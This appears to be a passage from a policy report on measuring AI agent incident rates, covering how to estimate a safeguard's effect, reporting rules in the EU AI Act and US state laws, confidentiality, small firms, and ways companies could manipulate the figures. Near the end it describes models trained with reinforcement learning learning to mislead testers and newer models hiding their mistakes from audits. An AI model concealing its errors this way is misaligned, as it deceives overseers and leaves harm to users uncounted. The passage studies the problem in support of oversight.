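The company also introduced a new safeguard at the start of year two and wants to credit it with the 67% fall. Another firm runs the same agents for similar customers but has not yet installed the safeguard. In year two, its agents completed 250 million tasks and it recorded 30 incidents. Its auditors estimate that it detects 75% of incidents, which gives 40 actual incidents, or 0.16 per million tasks.

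At that rate, the first company would have had 240 incidents in year two instead of 200. The safeguard therefore accounts for a 17% fall, from 0.16 to 0.133. The much larger drop from 0.40 to 0.16 probably came from something both firms shared, such as a better underlying model. Total harm also fell by 17%, but that fall is measured against year one, whereas the safeguard's effect is measured against what would have happened in year two without it.

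Even the 17% is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 45% fall to a 25% rise, mainly because the comparison firm recorded only 30 incidents. Each group would need about 4.3 billion tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, according to the earlier formula for detecting a reduction. The company should say that the safeguard's effect is unproven.

If the company instead used a random group of its own users as the comparison, it should count any incidents in that group in its total, including those the safeguard could have prevented.

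### What the law now collects

New laws in Europe and the United States require AI companies to report serious incidents, but mostly one at a time. Calculating a rate from those reports also requires exposure data and the share of incidents that get reported.

*The European Union's AI Act* has two rules on reporting serious incidents. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track these incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. It generally gives providers up to 15 days to tell national authorities, and less time after a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules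 until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Neither article requires exposure data or a detection rate, or makes providers publish their incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The law doesn't require developers to report exposure or detection rates. It also defines critical incidents narrowly, so most of the 200 incidents in the worked example would probably never be reported to the state.

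New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They must also publish their safety frameworks, which is different from publishing incident rates. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that disclosures will be unreliable until there are standards for them. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what goes wrong. These developers can't count tasks either, so a full incident statement would need data from the companies that deploy the models.

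Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Like the California and New York laws, it does not appear to require exposure data or detection rates. But auditors already inside a company could plant test incidents if the state asked them to.

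The OECD's reporting framework is a voluntary guide, so no one has to report or publish anything. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes its aim as consistent reporting across countries, and acknowledges that the incidents in the media are probably a small subset of the total. Shared definitions would make it possible to add up incidents from different places, but not to tell how many are missing from the count.

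Regulators could fill much of this gap by asking each company to report two more numbers a year, its exposure and an audited estimate of the share of incidents it detects. Other industries have produced the second number. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. At least ten other sources supplement the regulator's main reporting system.

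### Confidentiality, cost and small companies

Companies may object that exposure data reveal how much business they do. If a company publishes both its total incidents and its incident rate, anyone can divide one by the other to get the number of tasks. A company could instead give the exact figures to a regulator and publish only the percentage changes. In the worked example, readers would learn that the rate fell by 67% and total harm by 17%. They could work out that the number of tasks grew 2.5-fold, but not that it reached 1,500 million. This protects some secrets but also hides how many people the company harmed, so it seems acceptable for minor incidents and unacceptable for deaths.

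The case for confidentiality is stronger for individual reports than for incident totals. An account of how someone bypassed a safeguard could help the next attacker, and employees may stay silent if their report could lead to a fine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, and suggests a separate system for each. A company could report the details in confidence and still publish the totals.

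The logs are harder to protect, because keeping years of private conversations for new detectors to search creates a privacy risk. A company that deletes its logs quickly can still plant test incidents each year, but it can't also check its trend by running new detectors on old logs.

The workload is also a reasonable worry. Schrank and Madaline cite estimates that US infection-control staff spend about a quarter of their time counting infections, which leaves less time for preventing them. Counting takes this long largely because complicated definitions require someone to read each patient's record. AI companies already have their data in digital form, and a simple definition such as "the agent deleted data that the customer could not recover" is easier to automate. The work an audit takes also depends mainly on the number of planted incidents. Two hundred planted incidents measure the detection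 rate equally precisely whether the company handles a million tasks or a billion.

Small companies have too few incidents to measure their rates reliably. A start-up whose agents complete 5 million tasks a year at 0.4 incidents per million can expect two incidents a year, so its rate could double or drop to zero by chance. Hospitals have the same problem. *Applying the standardized infection ratio for reporting surgical site infections* tested the CDC's method in an Australian region. The typical hospital could calculate a ratio above zero in only 7% of quarters for knee replacements and in none for hip replacements.

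CDC suggests using a longer period when a hospital has too few predicted infections. Small AI companies could do the same, or pool their figures with other companies that use the same model. A company with no incidents should publish an upper bound instead of a rate of zero. If it ran 5 million tasks and detects every incident, the rule for zero events gives an upper bound of 0.6 incidents per million tasks. The bound rises to 1.2 if the company detects only half of its incidents. Regulators could reasonably excuse small companies from publishing trends while still requiring them to report every serious incident.

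### New ways to cheat

A company could manipulate any number in the statement, and exposure is probably the easiest. If the company in the example starts counting each task as two, its 1,500 million tasks become 3,000 million and its rate halves. Total harm stays at 200, which is one reason to publish it beside the rate. Any sensible policy would also require the company to restate year one after such a change. Auditors should check the number of tasks as carefully as the number of incidents. Medicare's audit of hospital infections failed to check exposure as carefully as infections.

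The company would be more tempted to misstate detection shares, because small changes in them have large effects. Suppose it claims that it detected 40% of incidents in year one and 90% in year two, when the true shares were 50% and 75%. Its estimates would become 300 and 167 incidents, and a 17% fall in harm would appear as a 44% fall. The company could get the same result by making the planted incidents hard to find in year one and easy to find in year two. The auditors should therefore design and plant the incidents themselves and keep their difficulty constant. Matias and Zhang call for strong rules on conflicts of interest in incident reporting, which would matter most for auditors paid by the company.

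A company could also move incidents into a lower severity band. Auditors can catch this by regrading a random sample from each band without seeing the company's grades. They should also sample reports the company rejected, or they would miss cases that managers had removed altogether.

Models may also distort the count. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this. If a newer model hides its mistakes better, real incidents could become harder to find while planted ones stay as easy to find as before. The audit would then overstate the detection share and understate harm. Customer complaints and refund claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on the model's account of what it did.
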